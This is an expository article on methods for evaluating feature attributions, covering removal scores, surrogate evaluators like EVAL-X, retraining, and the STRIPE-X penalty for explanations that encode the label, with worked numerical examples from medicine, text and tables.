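# Do methods for evaluating feature attributions work in medicine, tabular data and text generation?

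## What does it mean to evaluate a feature attribution, and for the evaluation to transfer?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It either scores each part of the input, called a feature, by how much the prediction depends on it, or picks out a subset of the features. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes several uses. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want to trace an error to its source. United States law requires lenders to state their main reasons for refusing credit, and researchers have proposed using attribution methods to draft these statements.

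An evaluation method is a procedure for judging whether an attribution is good. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classification and on sentiment analysis, where a model classifies a review as favourable or not. The methods may not work on clinical records, tables or generated text.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave early examples of feature attributions for three kinds of data. For a patient whom a model has classified as having the flu, the attribution lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For a photograph, it highlights the patches of pixels that raised the score of the predicted class. For text, they used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The attribution for one post put weight on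 "Posting" and "Host", words unrelated to religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. It is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, and the classifier's accuracy did not reveal this.

Scores can be turned into a subset by keeping the few features with the highest scores. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual next step, which is to leave the values of the kept features unchanged and replace each of the others with a baseline value, such as zero or the average. In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) treat the result as a pair consisting of the selection (which features the explanation keeps) and the values of those features. They separate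 the two because the selection can itself give away the label, a fault they call encoding.

### How the main methods produce an attribution

- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Features become known one at a time, in every possible order, and each receives the average change in the model's expected output at the moment it joins.
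- LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, switches random parts of the input off, records the model's outputs, and fits a small linear model to them, with most weight on the altered inputs closest to the original.
- Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input to the real one and adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the way.
- Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map for an image network by weighting the network's last convolutional feature maps according to their effect on the class score.
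- Learned selectors, such as L2X, INVASE and REAL-X, are separate networks that output a selection for any input in one pass. Their training objective favours small selections from which a predictor can recover the label.

These methods often disagree, and disagreement doesn't have to mean that one of them is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of one half. With the baseline (1, 0), it gives the first feature a score of zero and the second a score of one. Both answers are correct for their baselines. The paper also cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below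 0.5. Most real models have no agreed correct attribution to compare against, so evaluators have to rely on indirect tests.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning and "plausibility" for how convincing people find it. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. They suggest that the judge is worse off with a convincing explanation that is wrong about the model than with no explanation.

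Testing whether explanations help people does not show whether they are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights would not reflect what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out human judgement and human-made answer keys in tests of faithfulness. Much practice departs from this rule. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights match human ones, and medical studies that compare a heat map with a radiologist's outline use the same kind of measure. If the model relied on a mark outside the outline, a heat map that stays inside it is plausible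 but unfaithful.

### Explaining a model and explaining the data

Faithfulness assumes that the goal is to explain a model. Sometimes the user instead wants to know which features predict the disease, regardless of how a particular model uses them. Puli and colleagues distinguish these goals by where the labels come from. A researcher explaining the data takes both inputs and labels from the population, while one explaining a model takes the same inputs but gets the labels from the model. The rest of the mathematics can stay the same.

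The choice of SHAP version changes which features get credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The version of SHAP that breaks the statistical links between known and unknown features gave body mass index no credit. The version that keeps those links did give it credit, because knowing a person's body mass index shifts the expected waist circumference.

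Two further experiments by Chen and colleagues illustrate that neither version is right in general. For loan applicants, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, in the order given by each version. Following the version that breaks the links lowered the predicted risk of default far more. For gene activity in leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the version that keeps the links recovered more of the 40. The models were linear and the drug response was artificial, so the results illustrate the principle but don't show how often it matters. The distinction is still relevant to recent work. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions for tables from data and predictions alone, without access to the model, so it can only aim to explain the data.

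An evaluation has to match the attribution's purpose. Suppose a model ignores an informative blood test. An attribution that highlights the test describes the data correctly but not the model, and it will score well if the evaluation uses the patients' real diagnoses as labels.

### The families of evaluation

Removal-based scores are the most common. The evaluator removes features, or keeps only some of them, and records the change in the model's output. Write $s(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted class, and $R$ for the selected features. Two standard scores for text are

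$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(\text{all but } R).$$

A good selection has low sufficiency, because the selected words alone preserve the prediction, and high comprehensiveness, because removing them weakens it. A third score, infidelity, is the squared difference between the actual change in output when the input is randomly perturbed and the change implied by the attribution. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

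In a made-up example, a sentiment model gives "truly superb, wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being favourable. The probability is 0.80 for one or both adjectives without "truly", 0.95 for "truly" with either adjective, and 0.50 for "truly" alone. The explanation "superb" has a sufficiency of 0.15 and a comprehensiveness of zero, since "wonderful" can replace it. The explanation "truly" has a sufficiency of 0.45 and a comprehensiveness of 0.15. Sufficiency, where lower is better, favours "superb", while comprehensiveness, where higher is better, favours "truly". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such scores test different claims about the model, and that the choice between them must depend on how the explanation will be used.

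Removing features also produces inputs unlike any in the training data, and a model's output on such inputs may mean little. Evaluators can address this by retraining the model on the altered inputs. In the best-known version, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the evaluator deletes the top-scoring features from every example, trains a new model, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random deletions. However, retraining takes computing time, and it tests what a new model can learn from the remaining features rather than how the original model behaves.

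Surrogate evaluators need only one extra model. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced EVAL-X, which trains a predictor while hiding each feature with probability one half, so that it learns to estimate the label from any subset of features. An explanation scores well if the predictor assigns high probability to the correct label when given only the selected values. Because the hiding is random, the predictor can't learn to infer the label from which features were selected.

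A simpler method is to compare the attribution with expert annotation, which measures plausibility. The evaluator measures how much the attribution overlaps with a region or set of words that a person has marked, or checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the region.

Experimenters can plant a feature in the data so that part of the right answer is known. In one protocol for text, they insert a word that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. They need to confirm this because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) points out, a model can reach perfect accuracy on designed data in a way the designer didn't intend. If the model doesn't use the planted feature, an attribution that omits it is right.

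Randomisation checks replace the model's weights with random numbers, or train a model on shuffled labels, and test whether the attribution changes. Guided backpropagation, a once popular way of making image heat maps, failed because its maps looked much the same with random weights. The checks are easy to pass, and Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient.

| Family | What the evaluator must have | What the score is about |
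|---|---|---|
| Removal-based scores | A model to query on altered inputs; a baseline or deletion rule | The model |
| Retraining | Labelled training data; time for many training runs | Mainly the data |
| Surrogate evaluators | Many inputs with labels; a second model that predicts well from partial inputs | The data or the model, depending on the source of the labels |
| Overlap with expert annotation | Marked regions or words for each test input | Plausibility |
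| Planted features | Control over the data and usually the training; proof that the model uses the feature | The model, for that feature |
| Randomisation checks | Access to the weights, or the means to retrain on shuffled labels | Whether the attribution depends on the model or its training at all |

### Three senses of transfer

An evaluation can "work" on a new kind of data in three senses. The weakest is that the score can still be computed validly, meaning that its inputs exist and its operations make sense for the data. *NObSP* (2026) uses a removal-based correlation score for tables but deletes whole regions when it evaluates image heat maps, because changing single pixels does not suit maps that are much coarser than a pixel. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) picks two faithfulness scores from Quantus, a software toolkit of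 evaluation metrics, as well suited to classifying table rows. Choices like these establish whether a score can be computed validly, but not whether it separates good attributions from bad ones.

In a second sense, an evaluation transfers if its score ranks attribution methods in the same order on the new data. This is easy to check, but a change in order is hard to interpret, because the evaluation may have failed or the score may correctly reflect that the methods perform differently on the new data. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a method might be faithful for movie-review sentiment and unfaithful for question answering, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models.

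In the third sense, an evaluation transfers if it still gives a poor score to an explanation known to be bad. Testing this requires a case where the evaluator already knows the explanation is wrong, for instance because the model demonstrably ignores the feature that the explanation names.

The second can hold while the third fails. Suppose a surrogate evaluator predicts the model's yes-or-no answer from the one feature that an explanation selects. The explanation's score is how often the prediction matches the model's answer, and guessing matches half the time. An experimenter uses photographs and patient records to test three attribution methods and a deliberately bad explanation that always selects a feature the model ignores. This feature is a patch of background in the photographs and body mass index in the patient records, where the model uses waist circumference instead. The figures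 are invented.

| Explanation | Photographs | Patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90% | 85% |
| Method B | 80% | 76% |
| Method C | 70% | 66% |
| Feature the model ignores | 50% | 79% |

The three methods keep their order, so the evaluation would appear to transfer if a benchmark included only them. But the bad explanation has moved from last place to second. The background patch carries no information about the model's answer, whereas body mass index stands in for waist circumference and lets the surrogate recover much of the answer. The methods could also change places while the bad explanation stayed last, and the score would then still be useful to someone who only wanted to screen out bad explanations.

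## How can the choice of features give away the label, and which evaluations notice?

Puli and colleagues illustrate encoding with a deliberately useless explanation of why a patient has bacterial pneumonia and not a common cold. The explanation method examines the patient's whole medical record, then selects height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither feature has any bearing on the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which one was selected. An evaluation that only measures how well the explanation predicts the label will therefore give it an excellent score.

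For the formal definition, write $v$ for a set of features, $x_v$ for their values, and $E_v$ for an indicator that equals 1 if the explanation selects exactly the features in $v$ and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections and values $a$ that occur with positive probability,

$$y \not\perp\!\!\!\perp E_v \mid x_v = a .$$

In words, the label $y$ still depends on whether the explanation selected $v$, even when we already know the values of the features in $v$. For example, knowing that a patient is 180 cm tall doesn't change the probability of pneumonia, but the fact that the method selected height makes pneumonia almost certain.

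An explanation encodes if two conditions both hold: the values of the selected features don't determine whether it would select those features, and knowing that it did changes the probability of the label. A method that always selects the same features fails the first condition, so it never encodes, even if its selection is useless. A method that selects features at random fails the second. If an explanation doesn't encode, a reader can interpret the selected values without considering how the method chose them. The definition doesn't cover label leakage, a related fault of explanations computed with access to the true label.

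### Position, prediction and control flow

The pneumonia example is a case of position-based encoding, in which the label determines the position of the selected feature and the feature's value doesn't matter.

In prediction-based encoding, the method first predicts the label from the full input, then selects the features that most strongly indicate that label on their own. Puli and colleagues give the example of a review that describes the writer's day as terrible and the film as "not great". The review is unfavourable because of "not great", but the method selects "terrible" because that word alone is a stronger sign of an unfavourable review. If the day were terrible but the film good, the method would select something else, so the selection of "terrible" carries information about the label that the word itself does not.

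Marginal encoding involves a control-flow feature, which determines which other features matter for the label. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts death among patients with chest pain using troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, cardiac imaging is informative about the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may not come from the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that selects the relevant image and omits troponin is encoding, because the choice of image reveals the troponin result. This fault is harder to spot than the other two because the selected image does matter.

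Encoding can also arise in methods that weren't designed to produce it. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention-based model that fits its data as well as possible. A third feature determines which of two others gets the highest attention weight, but never gets the highest weight itself. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tested on logical tasks whether attribution methods leak information into the scores of inputs that never matter. Many of the methods did not in many of the tasks, but all of them could in a task that combined AND, OR and XOR.

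### How trained selectors learn to encode

L2X and INVASE train two networks together. A selector picks features, and a predictor sees their values, with the other features replaced by a fixed value such as zero. Because the networks learn together, the predictor can learn to infer the label from which features were selected. Jethani and colleagues consider training with a penalty on the number of selected features. They prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are no more classes than features, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input itself and encodes the label in its choice of feature.

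They found this behaviour on images of handwritten digits, where L2X selected a single pixel and its predictor predicted the correct digit 96.0% of the time. EVAL-X, the surrogate evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, was correct 11.4% of the time from the same pixels, which is about chance. The figures for INVASE were 93.1% and 50.3%.

In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) prove a broader result about what they call switch features, which affect the label only through the range their value falls in. A selector can omit a switch feature at least as often as the feature's most common range occurs, and the predictor can still infer the range from the omission. In their example, a café's profit depends on hot chocolate below 20°C and on iced drinks above it. The selector can omit the temperature on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means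 warm weather. The predictions are as good as before and the explanation is one feature shorter, so the training objective favours the omission.

For a switch with two equally likely ranges, that rate is one half. Ellinson and colleagues tested the prediction on synthetic tables with eleven features. The eleventh was the switch, and its sign decided which formula produced the label. INVASE selected the switch feature for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. When the researchers added the switch feature by hand, the share of relevant features that INVASE found rose from 83–90% to more than 99%, so the omission accounted for nearly all the features it had missed.

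Two methods remedy this. REAL-X, from Jethani and colleagues, trains its predictor separately on randomly masked inputs, so the predictor never learns the selector's code. Hide&Seek keeps the joint training but replaces each unselected value with a random draw from that feature's values in the data, which makes a replaced value hard to distinguish from a real one. Both methods selected the switch feature for every input in the median run. Strictly, Hide&Seek's guarantee requires replacement values consistent with the selected ones, but its draws ignore the relationships between features. It still found the switch feature more than 99% of the time when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9.

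A method that prevents the leak can still select the wrong features. Ellinson and colleagues also tested methods on a table of 30,000 credit-card clients, whose bills and payments were highly correlated, using labels generated from known formulas. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of relevant features that a method finds with the share of its selected features that are relevant. With age as the switch feature, Hide&Seek scored between 71 and 81 out of 100, INVASE between 57 and 74, and REAL-X between 52 and 66. On one formula without a switch, INVASE scored 100 and Hide&Seek scored 67.

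### A worked example with three bits

Puli and colleagues give an example small enough to calculate by hand. The features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent fair coin tosses with values 0 and 1. The label $y$ equals $a$ 90% of the time when $c = 1$, and equals $b$ 90% of the time when $c = 0$. The explanation shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but never shows $c$. This is marginal encoding, and $c$ corresponds to troponin.

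Suppose that the explanation shows $a = 1$. A reader who takes this at face value doesn't know $c$. Half the time the label copies $a$ and equals 1 with probability 0.9. The other half it copies $b$, which is unrelated to $a$, and equals 1 with probability 0.5. So

$$q(y = 1 \mid a = 1) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0.9 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.5 = 0.7 .$$

A reader who knows the rule can infer $c = 1$ from the appearance of $a$, so for this reader the probability is 0.9. The difference between 0.7 and 0.9 comes entirely from the selection.

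The EVAL-X score is the average logarithm of the face-value probability of the true label. The label matches the shown bit 90% of the time, so the encoding explanation scores

$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44$$

in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. Showing all three bits scores $0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx -0.33$, which is the best possible score here. Always showing $c$ scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, because $c$ alone is no help in predicting the label.

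The encoding explanation doesn't get the best possible score, but it outscores an explanation that doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues call an evaluation a weak detector if no encoding explanation gets the best possible score, and a strong detector if every non-encoding explanation outscores every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector. An explanation gets the best score only if the selected values predict the label as well as the full input does, and in that case the choice of features gives no further information about the label. The three-bit example proves that EVAL-X is not a strong detector.

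Weak detection would be enough if explanations could be as long as necessary, but people usually want short ones. If the explanation may show only one bit, no explanation scores higher under EVAL-X than the encoding one. REAL-X has the same problem because it maximises a surrogate's score minus a penalty for each selected feature. In the three-bit example, a second feature improves the score from −0.44 to −0.33. A penalty between about 0.12 and 0.25 nats per feature therefore makes the encoding explanation optimal for REAL-X, and with a higher penalty it is best to select nothing. Hide&Seek trades accuracy against the number of features, so it probably has the same problem.

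The proof of weak detection applies only to scores based on log probabilities, but Jethani and colleagues originally reported the surrogate's accuracy and its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones. In the three-bit example, accuracy doesn't distinguish the encoding explanation from the full input. The surrogate predicts that the label equals the shown bit and is right 90% of the time, as it would be with all three bits. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several encoding explanations scored the same as the optimal explanation on both measures.

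### Two ways to defeat EVAL-X

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to get good EVAL-X scores for explanations deliberately designed to encode the label. They had already done much the same with two other metrics, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They used film reviews and a classifier with 92.5% accuracy, and counted an encoding explanation as detected if the surrogate's accuracy or AUROC on the selected words was more than 10% below the classifier's.

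Their first scheme uses nothing from the classifier except its answer. It selects the words in the review that are most characteristic of that answer, based on how often they appear in favourable and unfavourable training reviews. With one word, the surrogate's accuracy was 61.5%, low enough to reveal the scheme. With ten words it was 83.7%, above the cutoff, and with a hundred it was 92.4%.

The second scheme exploits the surrogate. Someone with access to its weights can search each review for a single word that makes the surrogate repeat the classifier's prediction. The surrogate's accuracy then matches the classifier's exactly. To do without the weights, Hsia and colleagues trained four surrogates of their own on the same data and combined their votes. The real surrogate's accuracy was then 80% with ten words and 91% with a hundred.

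Puli and colleagues introduced weak detection partly in response. Their theorem rules out encoding only at the best possible score, and an explanation can come within 10% of that score and still encode. The theorem is therefore compatible with the experiments, especially since Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy and AUROC, which it doesn't cover. But the theorem helps little when comparing explanations on a benchmark, where none of them is likely to reach the best possible score.

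The first scheme's explanations are worse for some purposes than for others. The selected words do predict sentiment, so a user can learn something about the data from them, but almost nothing about how the classifier reached its answer. In a mixed review, the explanations also mislead the user about the data, because the scheme leaves out the words that suggest the opposite sentiment.

### Why retraining doesn't catch the hidden bit

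*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ROAR, which scores an attribution by how far accuracy falls after deleting features and retraining the model. Hooker and colleagues filled the deleted pixels with the average colour and trained five new networks for each setting. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while retrained networks still reached 63.53%. Most of the fall without retraining therefore came from the altered images being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information.

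In the three-bit example, ROAR removes the bit that the explanation shows. When $c = 1$, this leaves $b$ and $c$, but the label depends on $a$. When $c = 0$, it leaves $a$ and $c$, but the label depends on $b$. A retrained model therefore does no better than chance, and the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. ROAR gives the same score to an explanation that shows all three bits. The hidden bit $c$ remains in the data, but it is only useful in combination with the bit that ROAR has removed.

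ROAR should respond differently to position-based encoding. If it deletes height from the records of pneumonia patients and hair colour from the others, a retrained model can identify the pneumonia patients by which value is missing. Accuracy then doesn't fall, so the explanation happens to get the poor score it deserves. If the evaluator instead keeps the selected features, deletes the rest and retrains, the model can again use the pattern of missing values, and the explanation gets a high score. Jethani and colleagues object to retraining because the new model can learn the encoding. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) identifies a separate fault, a persistent bias in favour of blurry attributions.

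Puli and colleagues make a similar claim about FRESH, a method for text. They prove that it gives the encoding explanation its best score, but the proof depends on their incorrect description of FRESH as predicting the label from the words that the explanation did not select. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH as a way to build a classifier. A first model, trained on the full text, supplies importance scores. An extractor then keeps the highest-scoring words, usually 10% to 30% of the text. A new classifier uses only these extracts, both in training and in prediction. The extract is faithful by construction, because the new classifier receives no other input.

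The proof therefore doesn't apply to FRESH as published, but its conclusion still holds, because the classifier can learn the code rather than because the unselected features look uninformative. In the three-bit example, a new classifier trained on the shown bit learns that this bit matches the label 90% of the time. No classifier can do better with all three bits, so the encoding explanation still gets the best score. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't explain why it selected a particular extract, and that selection is where an encoding explanation hides its information.

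Their test with human readers resists some kinds of encoding better, because readers who haven't trained on the extracts can't have learned a code. Crowd workers classified film reviews correctly 92% of the time from FRESH's continuous extracts and 84% of the time from random passages. On a reading-comprehension task, the figures were 69% and 65%. Prediction-based encoding could still fool such readers, because a word like "terrible" suggests the right answer whatever it describes.

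### STRIPE-X and its penalty

Puli and colleagues designed STRIPE-X to be a strong detector. It takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for encoding, which they call ENCODE-METER:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi, \qquad \phi = \mathbb{E}\big[\, I(E_v ; y \mid x_v = a) \,\big].$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. It measures how much, on average, learning whether the explanation selected $v$ reduces uncertainty about the label for a reader who already knows the selected values. The average is over the explanations the method produces. The penalty is zero exactly when the explanation doesn't encode. The evaluator chooses the weight $\alpha$.

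For the three-bit example, take the case $a = 1$ again and write $H(p)$ for the uncertainty, in nats, about an event with probability $p$. At face value the label equals 1 with probability 0.7. If the reader also learns whether the explanation selected $a$, which amounts to learning $c$, the probability becomes 0.9 or 0.5, each half the time. So

$$\phi = H(0.7) - \tfrac12 H(0.9) - \tfrac12 H(0.5) \approx 0.611 - 0.163 - 0.347 \approx 0.10 .$$

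The other cases give the same number by symmetry. The encoding explanation drops below the one that always shows $c$ once $0.44 + 0.10\,\alpha$ exceeds $0.69$, at a weight $\alpha$ of about 2.5. Puli and colleagues used a weight of 20 in their experiments.

| Explanation | Surrogate accuracy | EVAL-X | Penalty $\phi$ | STRIPE-X at $\alpha = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three bits | 90% | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
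| $a$ or $b$, as $c$ dictates (encoding) | 90% | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always $a$ | 70% | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | 50% | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

STRIPE-X also has an absolute threshold, the negative entropy of the label. A non-encoding explanation can't score below it, because its selected values predict the label at least as well as no information would. For a yes-or-no label split evenly, the threshold is −0.69. If the estimates are accurate, a lower score indicates encoding even without another explanation to compare with.

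The theorem on strong detection guarantees only that for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, some weight ranks the two correctly. The weight can differ from pair to pair, and it must be very large if the explanation encodes only slightly. Suppose that the three-bit data had a fourth feature of pure noise. An explanation could use the noise to show all three bits for 99% of inputs and hide $c$ for the remaining 1%. By the definition it encodes, but its penalty is so small that at a weight of 20 it scores −0.33, far above the −0.69 for always showing $c$. No single weight is large enough for every case of this kind. This may not be a defect, since most users would prefer an explanation that is complete 99% of the time to one that always shows a useless bit.

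### Tests on simulated data, images and film reviews

The simulated tests by Puli and colleagues extend the three-bit example to five features, two of which are noise. In one version all the features are binary, and in the other all except the control-flow feature are continuous. The results agree with the theory. ROAR couldn't separate the marginal explanation from one that shows all the features. EVAL-X scored the marginal explanation higher (−0.4) than a constant, non-encoding explanation (−0.6). STRIPE-X scored the position-based, prediction-based and marginal explanations below the threshold. When limited to one feature, REAL-X produced the marginal explanation for at least 80% of inputs.

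The image test uses pictures made of four patches. The left side shows a colour, and the right side has two photographs, each of a cat or a dog. The label comes from the upper photograph if the colour is blue and from the lower one if it is red. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Explanation | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the relevant photograph | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
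| Always the lower photograph | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position-based encoding | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Prediction-based encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Marginal encoding | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR scores two of the encoding explanations the same as the correct one, and EVAL-X ranks the same two above the constant explanation. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations last. When limited to one patch, REAL-X matched the marginal explanation on every image.

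The test's success on marginal encoding depended on a large weight. With a weight of 10 instead of 20, the marginal explanation would have scored −0.64 and passed the threshold. Its two scores imply an estimated penalty of (0.87 − 0.41) / 20, or about 0.023. That is roughly a tenth of the true penalty if a model could recognise every cat and dog perfectly, which would be about 0.22. Blurry 32-by-32-pixel photographs may account for part of the gap.

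The third test used explanations written by Llama 3, Meta's 2024 language model. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews from a template, with one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film. A second sentence, the control-flow feature, either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked Llama 3 for the sentiment and for the words that explained it.

Llama 3's explanations had an EVAL-X score of −0.497 and an estimated penalty of 0.114, so their STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. The score was low because, in more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was. In one review, for example, the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow". Llama 3 selected only "hollow" when the review ended there, and only "resplendent" when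 a second sentence reversed the adjectives.

This is good evidence that STRIPE-X can detect marginal encoding in text that a language model has selected, but weaker evidence about language models in general. The prompt required Llama 3 to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select as few words as possible, and the second instruction may have encouraged the omission. The test also covers only one model, one prompt and one template.

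### What STRIPE-X needs from the data

To estimate the penalty, Puli and colleagues train a second model alongside the surrogate. It uses the values of the selected features to predict which features the explanation selected, once with the label as an additional input and once without. If the label improves the prediction, the selection carries information about the label.

Each selection has to recur often enough for the second model to learn when it occurs. An explanation that selects 4 words from a 20-word sentence can do so in 4,845 ways, so if 10,000 sentences were spread evenly over these selections, each would occur about twice. The published tests avoided this problem by using few selections. Their encoding explanations selected one of four patches or one of five features, and the Llama 3 test kept only the five most common selections, which excluded 1,864 of the 10,000 reviews. Evaluators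 could reduce the number of selections by grouping words into sentences or pixels into patches, but they might then miss encoding within a group. Puli and colleagues also describe a version that generates new inputs with the same selected values and runs the explanation method again on each. This avoids training a new model for every explanation, but it requires a generator that produces realistic inputs.

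The surrogate must also be able to estimate the label's distribution. This is easiest when the label takes a few values that all occur often, as in the published tests, and harder when the label is a rare diagnosis. If 1% of patients have a disease, the entropy of the label is only 0.056 nats, so the scores of all non-encoding explanations lie between −0.056 and zero. In the image test, estimation error alone appears to have lowered the correct explanation's score by 0.04 nats, which is most of that range.

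Finally, the surrogate and the second model have to be accurate. Puli and colleagues give an example in which the label depends on two features and two others are noise. A faulty surrogate predicts "yes" whenever it sees the first noise feature and "no" whenever it sees the second. An explanation that selects the first for positive cases and the second for negative ones then gets a perfect EVAL-X score. The penalty could still expose this explanation if the second model is accurate, because the selection depends on the label. Errors in the second model also matter, because STRIPE-X multiplies the penalty by 20. If the estimated penalty for always showing the lower photograph had been 0.02 instead of zero, that explanation's score would have fallen from −0.61 to −1.01, and STRIPE-X would have wrongly classed it as encoding.

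## What happens when a feature is removed, and why does it depend on the data?

A surrogate evaluator is trained on masked inputs, so it can handle missing features. Most other evaluations query the original model, which was usually trained only on complete inputs. An image classifier, for example, can't accept an image with missing pixels, so the evaluation has to replace each removed feature with another value. The available replacements differ between images, text and tables.

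Evaluators usually remove a pixel by replacing it with black, an average colour or the matching pixel from a blurred copy of the image. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways to remove a word. The evaluator can delete the word and close the gap, replace it with a special mask token, or replace its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the model) with zeros. The evaluator can also stop the model from attending to the word, or average the model's output over plausible substitutes.

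A table has fixed columns, so most models need a number in place of a removed laboratory value, such as zero, the column's average or a random draw. Some models accept a blank, but a blank in a hospital record may also carry information, because it can mean that the doctor saw no reason to order the test.

### Four scores for one patient

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, proposed sufficiency and comprehensiveness as measures of faithfulness. Both score a single selection of features, while insertion and deletion curves score a full ranking. For deletion, the evaluator removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and averages the model's output over the steps. For insertion, the evaluator starts from an input of only baseline values and restores the features in the same order.

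Write $x_{S \to r}$ for the input after the evaluator has replaced the features in $S$ with baseline values $r$. Let $R$ be the selection, $T_k$ the $k$ highest-ranked features out of $d$, and a bar "all the other features". Then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x_{\bar R \to r}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x_{R \to r}),$$

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s(x_{T_k \to r}), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s(x_{\bar T_k \to r}).$$

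The baseline $r$ appears in all four formulas, and an invented example shows how much it matters. A model computes a risk score as 0.1 × temperature + 0.5 × lactate + 0.01 × pulse. A patient has a normal temperature of 37°C, a high lactate of 5 and a fast pulse of 120, so the score is 3.7 + 2.5 + 1.2 = 7.4. The average patient has a temperature of 37°C, a lactate of 1 and a pulse of 70. One attribution ranks the features in the order lactate, pulse, temperature, and another ranks them temperature, lactate, pulse. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each attribution selects only its top feature.

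| Score | Zero baseline: lactate first | Zero baseline: temperature first | Average baseline: lactate first | Average baseline: temperature first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 4.9 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 2.87 | 1.63 | 5.07 | 5.90 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 4.53 | 5.77 | 7.23 | 6.40 |

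With a baseline of zero, the attribution that puts temperature first does best on all four scores, because setting body temperature to 0°C lowers the risk score more than setting any other feature to zero. With the average patient as the baseline, the attribution that puts lactate first does best on all four. Many analysts rescale their columns so that the average is zero, which makes the two baselines the same. Even then, replacing one value at a time can produce combinations that no patient has, because columns are correlated.

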